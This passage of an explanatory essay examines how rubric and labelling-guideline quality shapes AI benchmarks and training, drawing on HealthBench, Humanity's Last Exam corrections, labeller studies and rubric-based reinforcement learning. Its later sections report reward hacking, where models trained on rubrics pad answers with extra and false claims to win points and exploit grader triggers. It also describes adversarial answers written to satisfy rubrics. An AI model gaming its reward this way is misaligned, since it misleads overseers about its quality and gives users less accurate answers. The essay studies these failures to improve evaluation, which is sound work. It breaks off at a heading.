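HealthBench provides the largest public set of expert judgements about whether answers meet rubric criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes and reanalyses the data. Of the benchmark's 262 physicians, 186 gave a total of 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met". The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a model's response and one criterion. Two physicians judged most cases, and no case had more than five.

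The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases. HealthBench, presumably using a different calculation, reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians and about the same between models and physicians. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", chance agreement would be about 65%, which puts kappa near 0.37. This estimate is rough because it treats all the criteria as equally easy to meet, but it is well below what 77.5% agreement might suggest.

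Two of the experts recruited by Akyürek and colleagues agreed more closely when they graded the same answers to 101 legal and financial tasks, with an average kappa of 0.589. The criteria were written for individual questions, which may have made them easier to apply, but the subjects and graders also differed.

Better-worded criteria might not have helped the HealthBench physicians agree much more often. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between criteria explained 15.8% of the variation in whether a response passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% in whether physicians disagreed. Conversations with missing context or ambiguous phrasing had about 2.5 times the odds of a disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Criteria about seeking context produced the most disagreement, at 30%. The ibuprofen rubric includes a criterion of this kind, which penalizes recommending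 a dose without asking about kidney disease.

Every case used one of the same 34 criteria, on which physicians had already reached a consensus, so these results don't show that wording is unimportant. A hurried author's first draft could vary much more. The exercise is good evidence of how consistently physicians apply a few shared criteria, but it doesn't test whether the rest of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria are correct or complete.

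### Answers of known quality

Another check is whether a rubric scores a good answer higher than a bad one. In *FinProBench*, the good answer is a professional's real work, and the others are deliberately damaged or clearly weaker versions. The Canvas Medical clinicians had to pass a similar test with the best and worst notes for each case.

The choice of bad answer determines which faults the test can find. Answer C would expose a missing dosing penalty in the ibuprofen rubric, but answer B would not, because B still loses three points for not mentioning a pharmacist or doctor. Using several bad answers, each with a different defect, would make the test more demanding. Zhang and colleagues also tried their rubrics on answers they had held back, which helps catch criteria that fit the original samples too closely.

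Authors can also check a rubric's weights before using it. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a panel's view of which criteria were essential, and in 10 rubrics the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. Across all 60 rubrics in their set, an answer could fail one essential criterion and still keep up to 95% of its score, on average. GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel, so real specialists might disagree with it. But an author can reproduce the test by removing one essential point from a good answer and checking whether the score falls far enough.

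### Trying to earn points with a bad answer

A reviewer can also start from the rubric and write the worst answer that still scores well. For the ibuprofen rubric, this answer could be a short, plain one that states the interaction risk, recommends seeing a pharmacist, and tells the user to stop taking the blood-pressure tablets in the meantime. It earns all 10 points, although stopping the tablets could be dangerous. This reveals an omission in the rubric that the original three answers would not have exposed.

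*RubricArmor* (2026) automates this for rubrics written by models. It creates a poor answer that satisfies the rubric, then uses a separate check to confirm that the answer is defective. It then revises the rubric, verifies that the poor answer now scores lower, and reviews the new criteria before trying to create another such answer. Without that review, each revision could add a criterion that addresses only one answer.

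*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses the same idea to compare rubrics. For each of 400 prompts, GPT-4o tried to write an answer that satisfied a rubric but was poor in ways the rubric didn't cover, then rated the answer from 0 to 10. A high rating suggests that the rubric is thorough, because GPT-4o couldn't satisfy it without writing a decent answer. It could also mean that GPT-4o didn't search thoroughly enough for gaps or missed the flaws in its own answer. A failed attack is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one, especially when the attacker has less expertise in the subject than the rubric's author.

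### The case of Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented example of rushed review involves the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the vendor Scale AI. Each question has a reference answer and a rationale, which is the contributor's explanation of why that answer is right.

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify a rationale if that would take more than five minutes. They estimated three to five minutes per review, and each question received one to three reviews, so reviewers spent at most about 15 minutes at this stage on a question that might take a specialist hours to solve.

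In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for science, published an audit of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The audit combined human review with AI analysis and concluded that about 29% of the questions had answers that published research showed to be incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

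After the first review, the HLE team ran its own checks, including a student audit and a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting errors. In reply to FutureHouse, Phan and colleagues reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a biology, chemistry and health subset, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough. The figure for the whole benchmark was 15.4%. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many experts must object before an answer counts as doubtful. The team also announced HLE-Rolling, a version it would keep updating.

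Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba later attempted a full correction in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts checked each question while several models attempted it, and internal experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The share of original answers that were correct could be higher than the 27% accepted as released, because some repairs changed only the rationale, and an uncertain answer may still be right.

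One repaired question described a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece, and asked how often the second model would accept the drafts if both models were identical. The correct theoretical answer is always, but the answer key was "less than 100% of the time", on the grounds that hardware introduces small rounding differences.

GPT-5.2's accuracy rose after the corrections from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer changed, and from 33% to 43% on the full benchmark. The corrections raised the scores of all seven models compared but barely changed their ranking. They may favour models somewhat, because the models' attempts helped the experts find faulty questions.

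Errors remained in the original HLE set more than a year after FutureHouse's audit. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (September 2026) found that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had a wrong or physically impossible reference answer, and the errors were reported to the organisers.

Short reviews are probably only part of the explanation. The organisers kept questions that leading models failed to answer, and a question with a wrong answer key is very likely to pass that filter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. Rubric authors who look for "stumpers" face the same problem, because a model can seem to fail when the rubric is wrong.

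HLE is a test, so it is relevant to training only by analogy. A wrong answer key gives a model a misleading score but doesn't change the model, whereas a wrong criterion in training makes the wrong behaviour more likely. But an exam question usually depends on a single answer, while a rubric with 14 criteria can still work if a minor one is wrong.

### More scrutiny or another queue

Reviewers also have limited time. In the invented example of a $600 rubric, $200 was left for reviewers, managers and profit. Even if all $200 went to review, it would buy only two and a half hours at $80 an hour.

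That is enough for a careful reading but probably not for a proper agreement test. If two people each grade five answers on 14 criteria, they make 140 judgements. The instructors in *Exposía* took one to two hours to grade a proposal on 36 criteria and write feedback. At that pace, 140 judgements would take about four to eight hours, longer than some authors have to write the rubric.

Projects can save time by checking only a sample, as Akyürek and colleagues did for part of their quality control. Reading one rubric in ten should expose an author who is always vague, but it will miss about nine in ten isolated mistakes, such as a missing dosing penalty.

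Checking every item thoroughly is expensive even when the questions have definite answers. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a test based on university coursework, 17 experts spent 945 hours screening, revising and checking problems, and kept 449, which is about 2.1 hours per problem kept, including time spent on rejected ones. At the same rate, HLE's 2,500 questions would have needed about 5,300 hours, compared with roughly 420 hours for two five-minute reviews each. At $100 an hour, the difference would be almost $490,000.

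A second review isn't necessarily independent of the first. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) describes a review of questions for a dataset on conflicting evidence, in which the second reviewer could see all of the first reviewer's decisions. The two agreed on the type of conflict 94.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.92. In three of the queues, which held 343 records in total, the second reviewers accepted every first review. The first reviewers may have done good work, but the result would be the same if the second reviewers had accepted everything without reading it.

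This review covered a dataset, not rubrics, and there is no comparable public record of how vendors' reviewers behave under a deadline. ProfBench's reviewers asked for many changes, but its authors had several times longer per task than some vendors allow, and a vendor that hurries its authors may hurry its reviewers too. Barber and Denain's interviewees already described quality control as a bottleneck.

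Returning a rubric to its author also helps only if the author has time to fix it. If the delivery date stays the same, the author may make a quick patch, and the reviewer, facing the same deadline, has a reason to accept it. A vendor could measure how much its reviews help by slipping rubrics with known faults into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, first at the normal pace and then with twice as much time.

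## When people apply an unclear guideline

When reviewers miss a fault in a guideline, the labellers are the first to run into it. Labellers who can't tell what the author wanted can sometimes ask. The InstructGPT team took questions in a shared chat room, but labellers who work through a vendor often have no contact with the author. They have to guess the intention, copy the examples or apply their own standards. The studies and cases below, which cover labellers and crowd workers, can show what an unclear guideline does to the data. None of them records how many hours the author spent on the instructions, so they can't show whether a longer deadline would have made the guideline clearer.

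### Gaps that readers don't notice

Crowd workers generally find instructions clear enough when they read them. Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017) had workers rate the clarity of 7,100 tasks from Mechanical Turk. *Confusing the Crowd* (Wu and Quinn, 2017) reports that the instructions were moderately clear, and that average clarity rose and fell over a year with no steady trend. Requesters as a group apparently did not get better at writing instructions, although newcomers may have replaced those who had learned.

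Wu and Quinn had workers rate 135 tasks by different requesters. On a scale of 1 to 5, the vocabulary averaged 4.25 and the description of the required data averaged 3.99. Yet 77% of the requesters had not explained their criteria for accepting or rejecting work. The workers may have given high ratings despite this because they rated screenshots of the tasks and didn't do them. Similarly, a labeller can read a medical guideline without difficulty and discover that it has no rule on doses only when an answer recommends a dose.

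Filling such a gap may mean that fewer people take the task on platforms where workers choose their own. Wu and Quinn posted eight versions of one task, each done by 15 workers. The version that explained the acceptance criteria was 199 words long, about twice the average of the others. The share of viewers who took it on was 45 percentage points lower than for a version that ignored all the usual advice. Wu and Quinn suspect that the length put people off. Vendor staff can't skip a long guideline so easily, but they may skim it.

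### Falling back on personal standards

When instructions leave a question open, labellers tend to answer it as they would have with no instructions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
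|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The second group was supposed to apply a common standard, but its members agreed no more often than people giving personal opinions. The posts that divided one group also did not differ systematically from those that divided the other. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little instruction tend to apply their own views. A hurried author might write only a short definition, so a lab could believe it had collected judgements under one rule when it had collected 20 people's opinions.

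But more detail doesn't always help. *Disambiguating sentiment annotation* (Äyräväinen, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the University of Bath in which 106 crowd workers labelled 252 sentences as positive, negative, mixed or neutral. Half the workers received a few lines of instructions with two examples. The other half received a definition of sentiment, three examples of each label, and rules for nine kinds of ambiguous sentence. A week later, everyone labelled 72 of the sentences again.

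| Result | Minimal instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Same person gave the same label a week later | 80.2% | 76.8% |
| Individual labels that matched the intended one | 67% | 70% |
| Majority labels that matched the intended one | 79% | 86% |
| Average time for the first session | 52 minutes | 68 minutes |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects agreement for chance. By this measure, people with minimal instructions agreed significantly more than people with detailed ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. However, their majority verdicts were further from those the detailed instructions were meant to produce.

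Much of this comes from sentences with conflicting feelings. Under the detailed rules, a sentence is labelled by its stronger feeling, so "I liked the food, but the waiter was very rude" is negative. Over 90% of the minimal group labelled sentences like this as mixed. In the detailed group, about 40% followed the rule and about 50% still chose "mixed". Äyräväinen and colleagues attribute the minimal group's agreement to a shared intuition that also made the task easier. The instructions may have contributed, because their only example of a mixed sentence was a milder complaint about a rude waiter.

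A lab that picked the guideline with the highest agreement would therefore have picked the one that conveyed less of what it wanted.

Some people in the detailed group knew the rule and rejected it. One person labelled sentences about Norway and Sweden as neutral because they were statements of fact, despite recalling that the instructions counted a similar sentence, "England beat France", as positive. In a questionnaire, 45% of the group agreed that they had often checked the instructions, and 45% disagreed.

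Differences between the two experiments could explain their opposite results. Röttger and colleagues used real posts and two labels. The Bath researchers used four labels and sentences chosen for their ambiguity, and their rules required people to weigh one feeling against another. Several participants found that hard or felt it went against their instincts. Detail probably helps most when a rule is easy to apply and labellers don't mind applying it. An author working alone can't judge either condition, which is another reason to try out a guideline first.

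### Copying the examples

Examples give labellers something concrete to follow, but labellers may follow them too closely. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets in which crowd workers had written questions and other items for testing language models. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared one simple word pattern, as did about 61% of the workers' items. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, 36% of the instruction examples and almost 60% of the workers' questions asked for a name, in wording such as "What is the first name of...".

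To check whether the tasks themselves called for such questions, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without examples in the instructions. Among questions about how long events last, "how long" appeared in 68% of those written by people who had seen examples and 38% of those by people who hadn't. The corresponding figures for the name pattern were 32% and 8%. Only ten students took part, but the differences are large.

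The copied patterns also inflated models' test scores. Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of T5, a 2020 language model, and scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 on items with and without the pattern, averaging the scores over several datasets.

| Model | Training items | Score on items with the pattern | Score on items without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Only those with the pattern | 55.9 | 42.2 |
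| Smaller | All | 56.4 | 52.4 |
| Larger | Only those with the pattern | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| Larger | All | 54.8 | 53.4 |

If most of a test's items have the pattern, the model looks better at the task than it is. The larger model was less affected, but the first row of the table exaggerates the difference between the two sizes. The smaller model's averages include the DROP dataset, which had by far the biggest gap in that row. For DROP, the researchers used a different model, Numnet+. Without DROP, the average gap shrinks from 13.7 points to 8.6. All these models are far weaker than current ones, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

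People did the copying, so it could still happen today. These workers wrote items rather than judging answers, so they most resemble contractors who write example answers for a model to imitate. If every sample answer in a medical guideline ends by telling the user to see a doctor, the contractors' answers may end that way too, even when the question is about a paper cut. Labellers who rank answers might also favour ones that resemble the samples, but Parmar and colleagues didn't test this.

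Adding more examples of the same kind may not solve the problem. In five of the datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' items than in the instructions, and those five had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples instead. One way to provide them is to show each worker a different random selection from a growing pool. Once the pool exists, this takes the author little extra time, but somebody has to check that the examples are sound.

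### Disagreement that a lab may want

Whether disagreement between labellers is a problem depends on the guideline's purpose. Röttger and colleagues distinguish *prescriptive* guidelines, which ask labellers to apply one view whatever they think themselves, from *descriptive* ones, which ask for their own view. A social media company enforcing a content policy needs a prescriptive guideline, and if its labellers disagree, either someone has misapplied the guideline or the guideline is inadequate. A researcher studying how opinions about hate speech differ needs a descriptive guideline, because the labellers' disagreement is what the researcher wants to measure.

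Whoever writes a prescriptive guideline may choose a view that disregards minorities. A descriptive guideline makes it hard to tell an unusual opinion from a careless mistake. It also needs many labellers to represent a population, and taking a majority vote at the end discards the differences it was meant to record.

Röttger and colleagues object most to guidelines whose writers haven't decided whether labellers should apply one view or their own, because the resulting data neither apply one view consistently nor show the range of views. A lab may need both approaches for the same answer. For example, labellers need one rule on whether a chatbot should recommend an ibuprofen dose without asking about kidney disease, but each could judge for themselves whether its tone is warm enough. The writer can state which approach applies in one sentence per question, which makes this one of the quicker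 improvements to a rushed guideline.

A guideline that asks for an opinion still has to make clear what the opinion is about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that "helpful" can mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. These labellers may seem to have different values when they are only answering different questions. Asking them twice won't reveal the problem, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently. The lab would have to ask labellers how they understood the word, or compare groups statistically.

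Labellers may also have no real opinion and answer because the form requires it. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent labellers from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The verdict therefore depends partly on which labellers the lab includes, though the change doesn't prove that the remaining labellers were right.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that most disagreements in human preference data had causes such as underspecified tasks or differences over response style, which is evidence against treating them all as random error. Some of the vagueness may have been in users' requests. Guideline authors can't control those requests, but they can tell labellers how to handle vague ones.

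### How a split vote becomes a habit

Reward models usually contain no record of whether people disagreed. Most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT had only one labeller each, so people who would have disagreed about a pair rarely both judged it. A reward model is trained so that the difference between two answers' rewards represents the log odds that a labeller will prefer one to the other.

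Suppose a guideline on self-harm has no rule about hotlines, and 60% of the time labellers choose an answer with a US hotline number over an otherwise identical one without it. The odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so the reward difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. This preference is weak, but reinforcement learning can strengthen it.

InstructGPT's training maximised the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In theory, if nothing else affects the choice, the best possible result under such a scheme satisfies:

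new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference ÷ penalty strength)

With an invented penalty strength of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that initially gave each answer half the time would end up including the US number about 98% of the time. The effect would normally be smaller because real training stops short of this ideal and reward models make mistakes. But the model's answers can still be more lopsided than the labellers' 60–40 split.

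By the same arithmetic, an evenly divided vote produces no reward difference. Labellers' individual guesses can therefore cancel out, while a guess that most of them share will reach the model. Ouyang and colleagues found signs that labellers judged answers in similar ways. They divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted the choices of the group left out of their training 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups included in it. Shared instructions are one possible reason, along with shared tastes and the fact that some answers were plainly better.

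### Cases from language models

In an early example, an instruction to labellers may have made InstructGPT too cautious. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed factors such as the ball's size and density. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this habit came partly from telling labellers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about uncertainty. Labellers may have preferred cautious answers even to easy questions, and the reward model may have learned that preference. The instruction was sensible but made no exception for questions with an obvious answer. The researchers didn't retrain the model with different wording to test their suspicion, and they called for more study of how instructions affect models.

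The same team changed its instructions during the project. Labellers at first marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this required them to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. They also had labellers put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The finished model usually followed users' instructions even when that could cause harm, as one would expect from the training priority. The researchers had chosen that priority deliberately rather than overlooking the problem in a hurry.

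The hotline example is based on a real case. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which some labellers ranking answers to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Mu and colleagues warn that when instructions are underspecified, labellers may have to rely on personal biases. The example shows a mistake in the labellers' rankings, not in the behaviour of a model trained on them.

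Mu and colleagues gave detailed rules to an automatic grader during training instead of relabelling data to correct such mistakes. Their model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. The whole method had changed, so the higher score can't be attributed to clearer rules alone.

Stating an assumption is better than leaving labellers to supply one, because readers can then see it and object to it. The guideline for *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) tells labellers to assume that the user is in North America or Western Europe. This assumption ignores most of the world, and a US hotline number would still be useless to a user in France.

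More recent work suggests that clear guidelines still matter for reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports substantially better reward models when the preference data were well structured, verified and collected under clear protocols. These changes were made together, so the benefit of the protocols alone is unknown. Even trained labellers kept finding pairs of answers they couldn't confidently rank, and a better guideline may not resolve them all.

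OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how far a small, unintended preference can spread, though the case involves a reward signal and not, as far as is known, a labelling guideline. OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins, and the paper traces this to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward meant to encourage that personality tended to score answers higher when they mentioned these creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

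The habit also spread to answers without that personality, where mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate during training, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's own answers as later training data. By the time the company found the cause, it had begun training GPT-5.5, which had the habit too. If labellers shared an unintended preference about one kind of answer, that preference could presumably spread to other kinds in the same way.

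OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing the rewards for answers with and without the words. A fault in a guideline is harder to trace, because labellers usually record their verdict but not the rule behind it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that they record both. With such records, the InstructGPT team could have found every ranking that relied on the line about humility and reconsidered only those. Recording the rule would take an extra click and slow labellers down, but a "no rule covers this" option would show the author gaps in the guideline while labelling is still going on.

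## When a model is trained directly on a rubric

When a model is trained directly on a rubric, there are no labellers between the author and the model, so the author's omissions and mistakes go straight into training. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how different rubrics affect a model. Models wrote most of those rubrics, and none of the experiments varied how much time an author had, so what they imply about deadlines depends on which mistakes hurried authors tend to make.

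### How a group's scores change the model

GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these experiments, gives each answer a number called its advantage. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, give the usual formula, which also has a tiny constant to prevent division by zero:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

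A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The table applies the formula to the three ibuprofen answers, first with the full rubric (average 0.63) and then without the dosing penalty (average 0.9).

| | Score, full rubric | Advantage | Score, no penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (safe) | 1.0 | +1.28 | 1.0 | +0.71 |
| Answer B (gives a dose, no referral) | 0.3 | −1.16 | 0.7 | −1.41 |
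| Answer C (gives a dose) | 0.6 | −0.12 | 1.0 | +0.71 |

Without the penalty, answer C gets as much encouragement as answer A. The division also magnifies small score differences when the answers have similar scores. Removing the penalty narrows the range of scores from 0.7 to 0.3 but moves B's advantage further from zero. A badly weighted line worth one or two points could therefore have a large effect once the model meets most of the other criteria. Some versions of the algorithm avoid this by skipping the division.

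Answer B also recommends a dose, and training discourages it either way. So the shorter rubric neither rewards nor penalizes doses as such, and they become more common only if they tend to appear in answers that score well on the remaining lines. That seems likely here, since a fuller answer has more room to mention the interaction risk, the pharmacist and a dose.

### Errors that average out

Graders make mistakes even when the rubric is sound. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 10% of the answers that fail a criterion and wrongly fails 20% of those that meet it. An answer that meets the criterion then gets the points 80% of the time, and one that doesn't gets them 10% of the time. The difference is the strength of the signal that reaches the model:

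signal = 1 − share wrongly passed − share wrongly failed = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7

If the mistakes are random, meeting the criterion still raises the reward on average, and the model should learn it more slowly. If meeting the criterion has no effect on the average reward, the model learns nothing about it, and if meeting it lowers the average reward, the model learns to do the opposite.

The same scale can describe faults in the rubric itself. A missing criterion has a signal of zero, because answers get the same points whether or not they would meet it. A line that rewards calling ibuprofen safe for everyone has a signal of −1 if the grader applies it perfectly, so a better grader makes that fault worse.

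Most of the experiments that Gupta and Joshi review come from mathematics and programming, where programs check the answers. In one, the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Other models handle wrong rewards less well. For example, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

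Errors with a pattern can do far more damage. In another experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers to arithmetic problems if the answers contained the word "python". The share of problems the model solved fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

The review reports that performance declined only gradually when rubrics were incomplete, but scores fell from 23.4 to 2.9 when criteria were negated. This is consistent with an omitted criterion providing no signal and a negated one providing a negative signal. It also suggests that many omissions do limited harm.

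How much an omission matters probably depends on how many rubrics share it. Suppose a lab trains on 1,000 rubrics about medicines, and each author independently has a 20% chance of forgetting the dosing penalty. About 800 rubrics would still include it. If the model applies what it learns about one medicine to others, it would still learn the right lesson, though somewhat less strongly. But if all the authors started from the same template or consulted the same chatbot, the penalty could be missing from all 1,000, and no other rubric would make up for it. There would also be no other rubric to make up for an omission if only one prompt raises a particular danger.

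Labs can reduce random grading errors without rewriting the rubric. *RAR^2* (2026) describes a method that collects several verdicts from the grader, estimates how reliable each criterion is, and drops the unreliable ones. Models trained this way did better than strong alternatives on three tests, including HealthBench. The dropped criteria can include those that call for judgement, as the student proposals in *Exposía* suggest, but here the benefit apparently outweighed that loss. The method can't help with a fault that the grader applies consistently, or with a criterion missing from the rubric, since a missing criterion produces no verdicts to measure.

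### How much the rubric's author matters

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations with different kinds of reward and tested each version on 1,000 other conversations. In the rubric runs, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. Some of the model-written rubrics drew on a reference answer as a substitute for an expert's knowledge.

| What the model learned from | Test score |
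|---|---|
| Copying expert answers, with no reward | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's overall mark, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did about as well as model-written ones that drew on reference answers, even though physicians also wrote the rubrics for the test. Adding reference answers raised the score of model-written rubrics by 3.9 points. Knowing what a good answer contains may therefore matter more than who writes the criteria. An expert with only an hour might do better to write a good answer, let a model turn it into criteria, and add the unusual cases that models tend to miss.

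The choice of model to write the rubrics mattered less. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, and those from the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, led to a higher score than those from a model more than four times its size. Mediocre rubrics don't seem to lower the average score much.

In a separate comparison, Gunjal and colleagues used one fixed list of generic criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and containing correct information. It did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what each question required. An author who pastes in stock criteria to meet a deadline produces a similar rubric.

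Two features of the experiment may have hidden some of the harm from bad rubrics. First, the grader gave each answer one overall score, so it could penalize a dangerous answer even if no criterion mentioned the danger, which a grader that adds up points cannot do. Second, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test, so a model that had learned to get high scores from that grader would have kept its advantage in the test.

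Grading experiments show larger effects from bad rubrics. *C2* (2026) prepared one good and one poor rubric for each of 300 examples and varied the ratio of good to poor rubrics from 9:1 to 1:9. A judge that couldn't assess the rubrics was highly sensitive to this ratio, and poor rubrics could make it less accurate than no rubric. The full C2 system could ignore a rubric it classified as misleading, which helped more as poor rubrics became more common. The experiment tested judging, but did not train a model on the results.

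### What happens when penalties are missing

Gunjal and colleagues also removed parts of their model-written rubrics and trained again.

| Rubrics used in training | Test score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 37.2% |
| Without the criteria about mistakes to avoid | 37.2% |
| Without labels for how important each criterion is | 38.8% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

The second row doesn't fit the ibuprofen example well, because removing every penalty made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the models had written poor penalties, since anticipating serious mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise. One of their published rubrics, about a patient whose blood is too acidic, supports this. Its only penalty is for failing to mention the risk of correcting the problem too quickly. Another line already rewards explaining that risk, so deleting the penalty removes very little.

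The test may also have missed the effect, because a dangerous mistake in one answer out of a hundred barely changes an average. Small differences in these scores may mean little, since what looks like nearly the same setup scored 35.9% in the first comparison and 37.2% in the second.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) looked for the damage more directly. They used model-written rubrics to train a version of Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared the answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it.

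After medical training with an accurate grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

| Quality (rated 1 to 7) | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
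| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the points, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, while its rate on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

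Under such a rubric, a model can raise its expected score by writing more. Suppose another paragraph has a 30% chance of satisfying a line worth 5% of the points and a 20% chance of containing a false statement that no line covers. On average the paragraph adds 1.5 percentage points to the score, and a false statement would not lower it.

Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they did not add penalties to the same rubrics and retrain. They also ran each setup only once and used other models as judges. But language models that grade answers often favour long ones, so the judges' preference for the shorter answers from before training is more convincing than the opposite result would have been.

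HealthBench's physicians wrote more criteria about things to avoid, but these still carried only 22.5% of the points, so the imbalance is not limited to models. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong, and a hurried author is likely to do the easier part first.

### Criteria that earn credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained with GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper and less accurate grader that Gunjal and colleagues used in their experiments. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the model had just started to meet according to the grader, and counted how many of them all three stronger judges rejected.

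| Grader during training | Subject | Credit rejected at first | Credit rejected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21% throughout | No upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28% throughout | No upward trend |

With the weaker grader, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training score kept rising. A lab that watched only the training score would have kept training well past that peak.

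The grader made these mistakes, but the way authors word criteria probably affects how often it can make them. In 36% of the 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, the answer met only some parts of a criterion that had several, such as "short and plain". In another 35%, the grader credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or topic instead of the specific one required.

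The proportions were nearly the same for both graders, although the weaker one made about seven times as many mistakes. Splitting compound criteria might therefore help even a lab that has a good grader. However, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which sets out principles for rubrics written by people, warns that applying the one-test-per-criterion rule literally makes the reward worse, and recommends using the smallest unit that is still meaningful.

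The same work warns against taking a prompt too literally. If a user writes "improve my Spanish", a literal rubric might reward a list of beginner vocabulary, even though the message shows that the user already speaks some Spanish. A model trained on many such rubrics would learn to respond to the wording of requests and ignore their context. To prevent this, the rubric authors read several answers and restate what the user wants and why before writing criteria. This takes time, and an author with a short time target would be tempted to skip it.

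### How soon a model finds a shared fault

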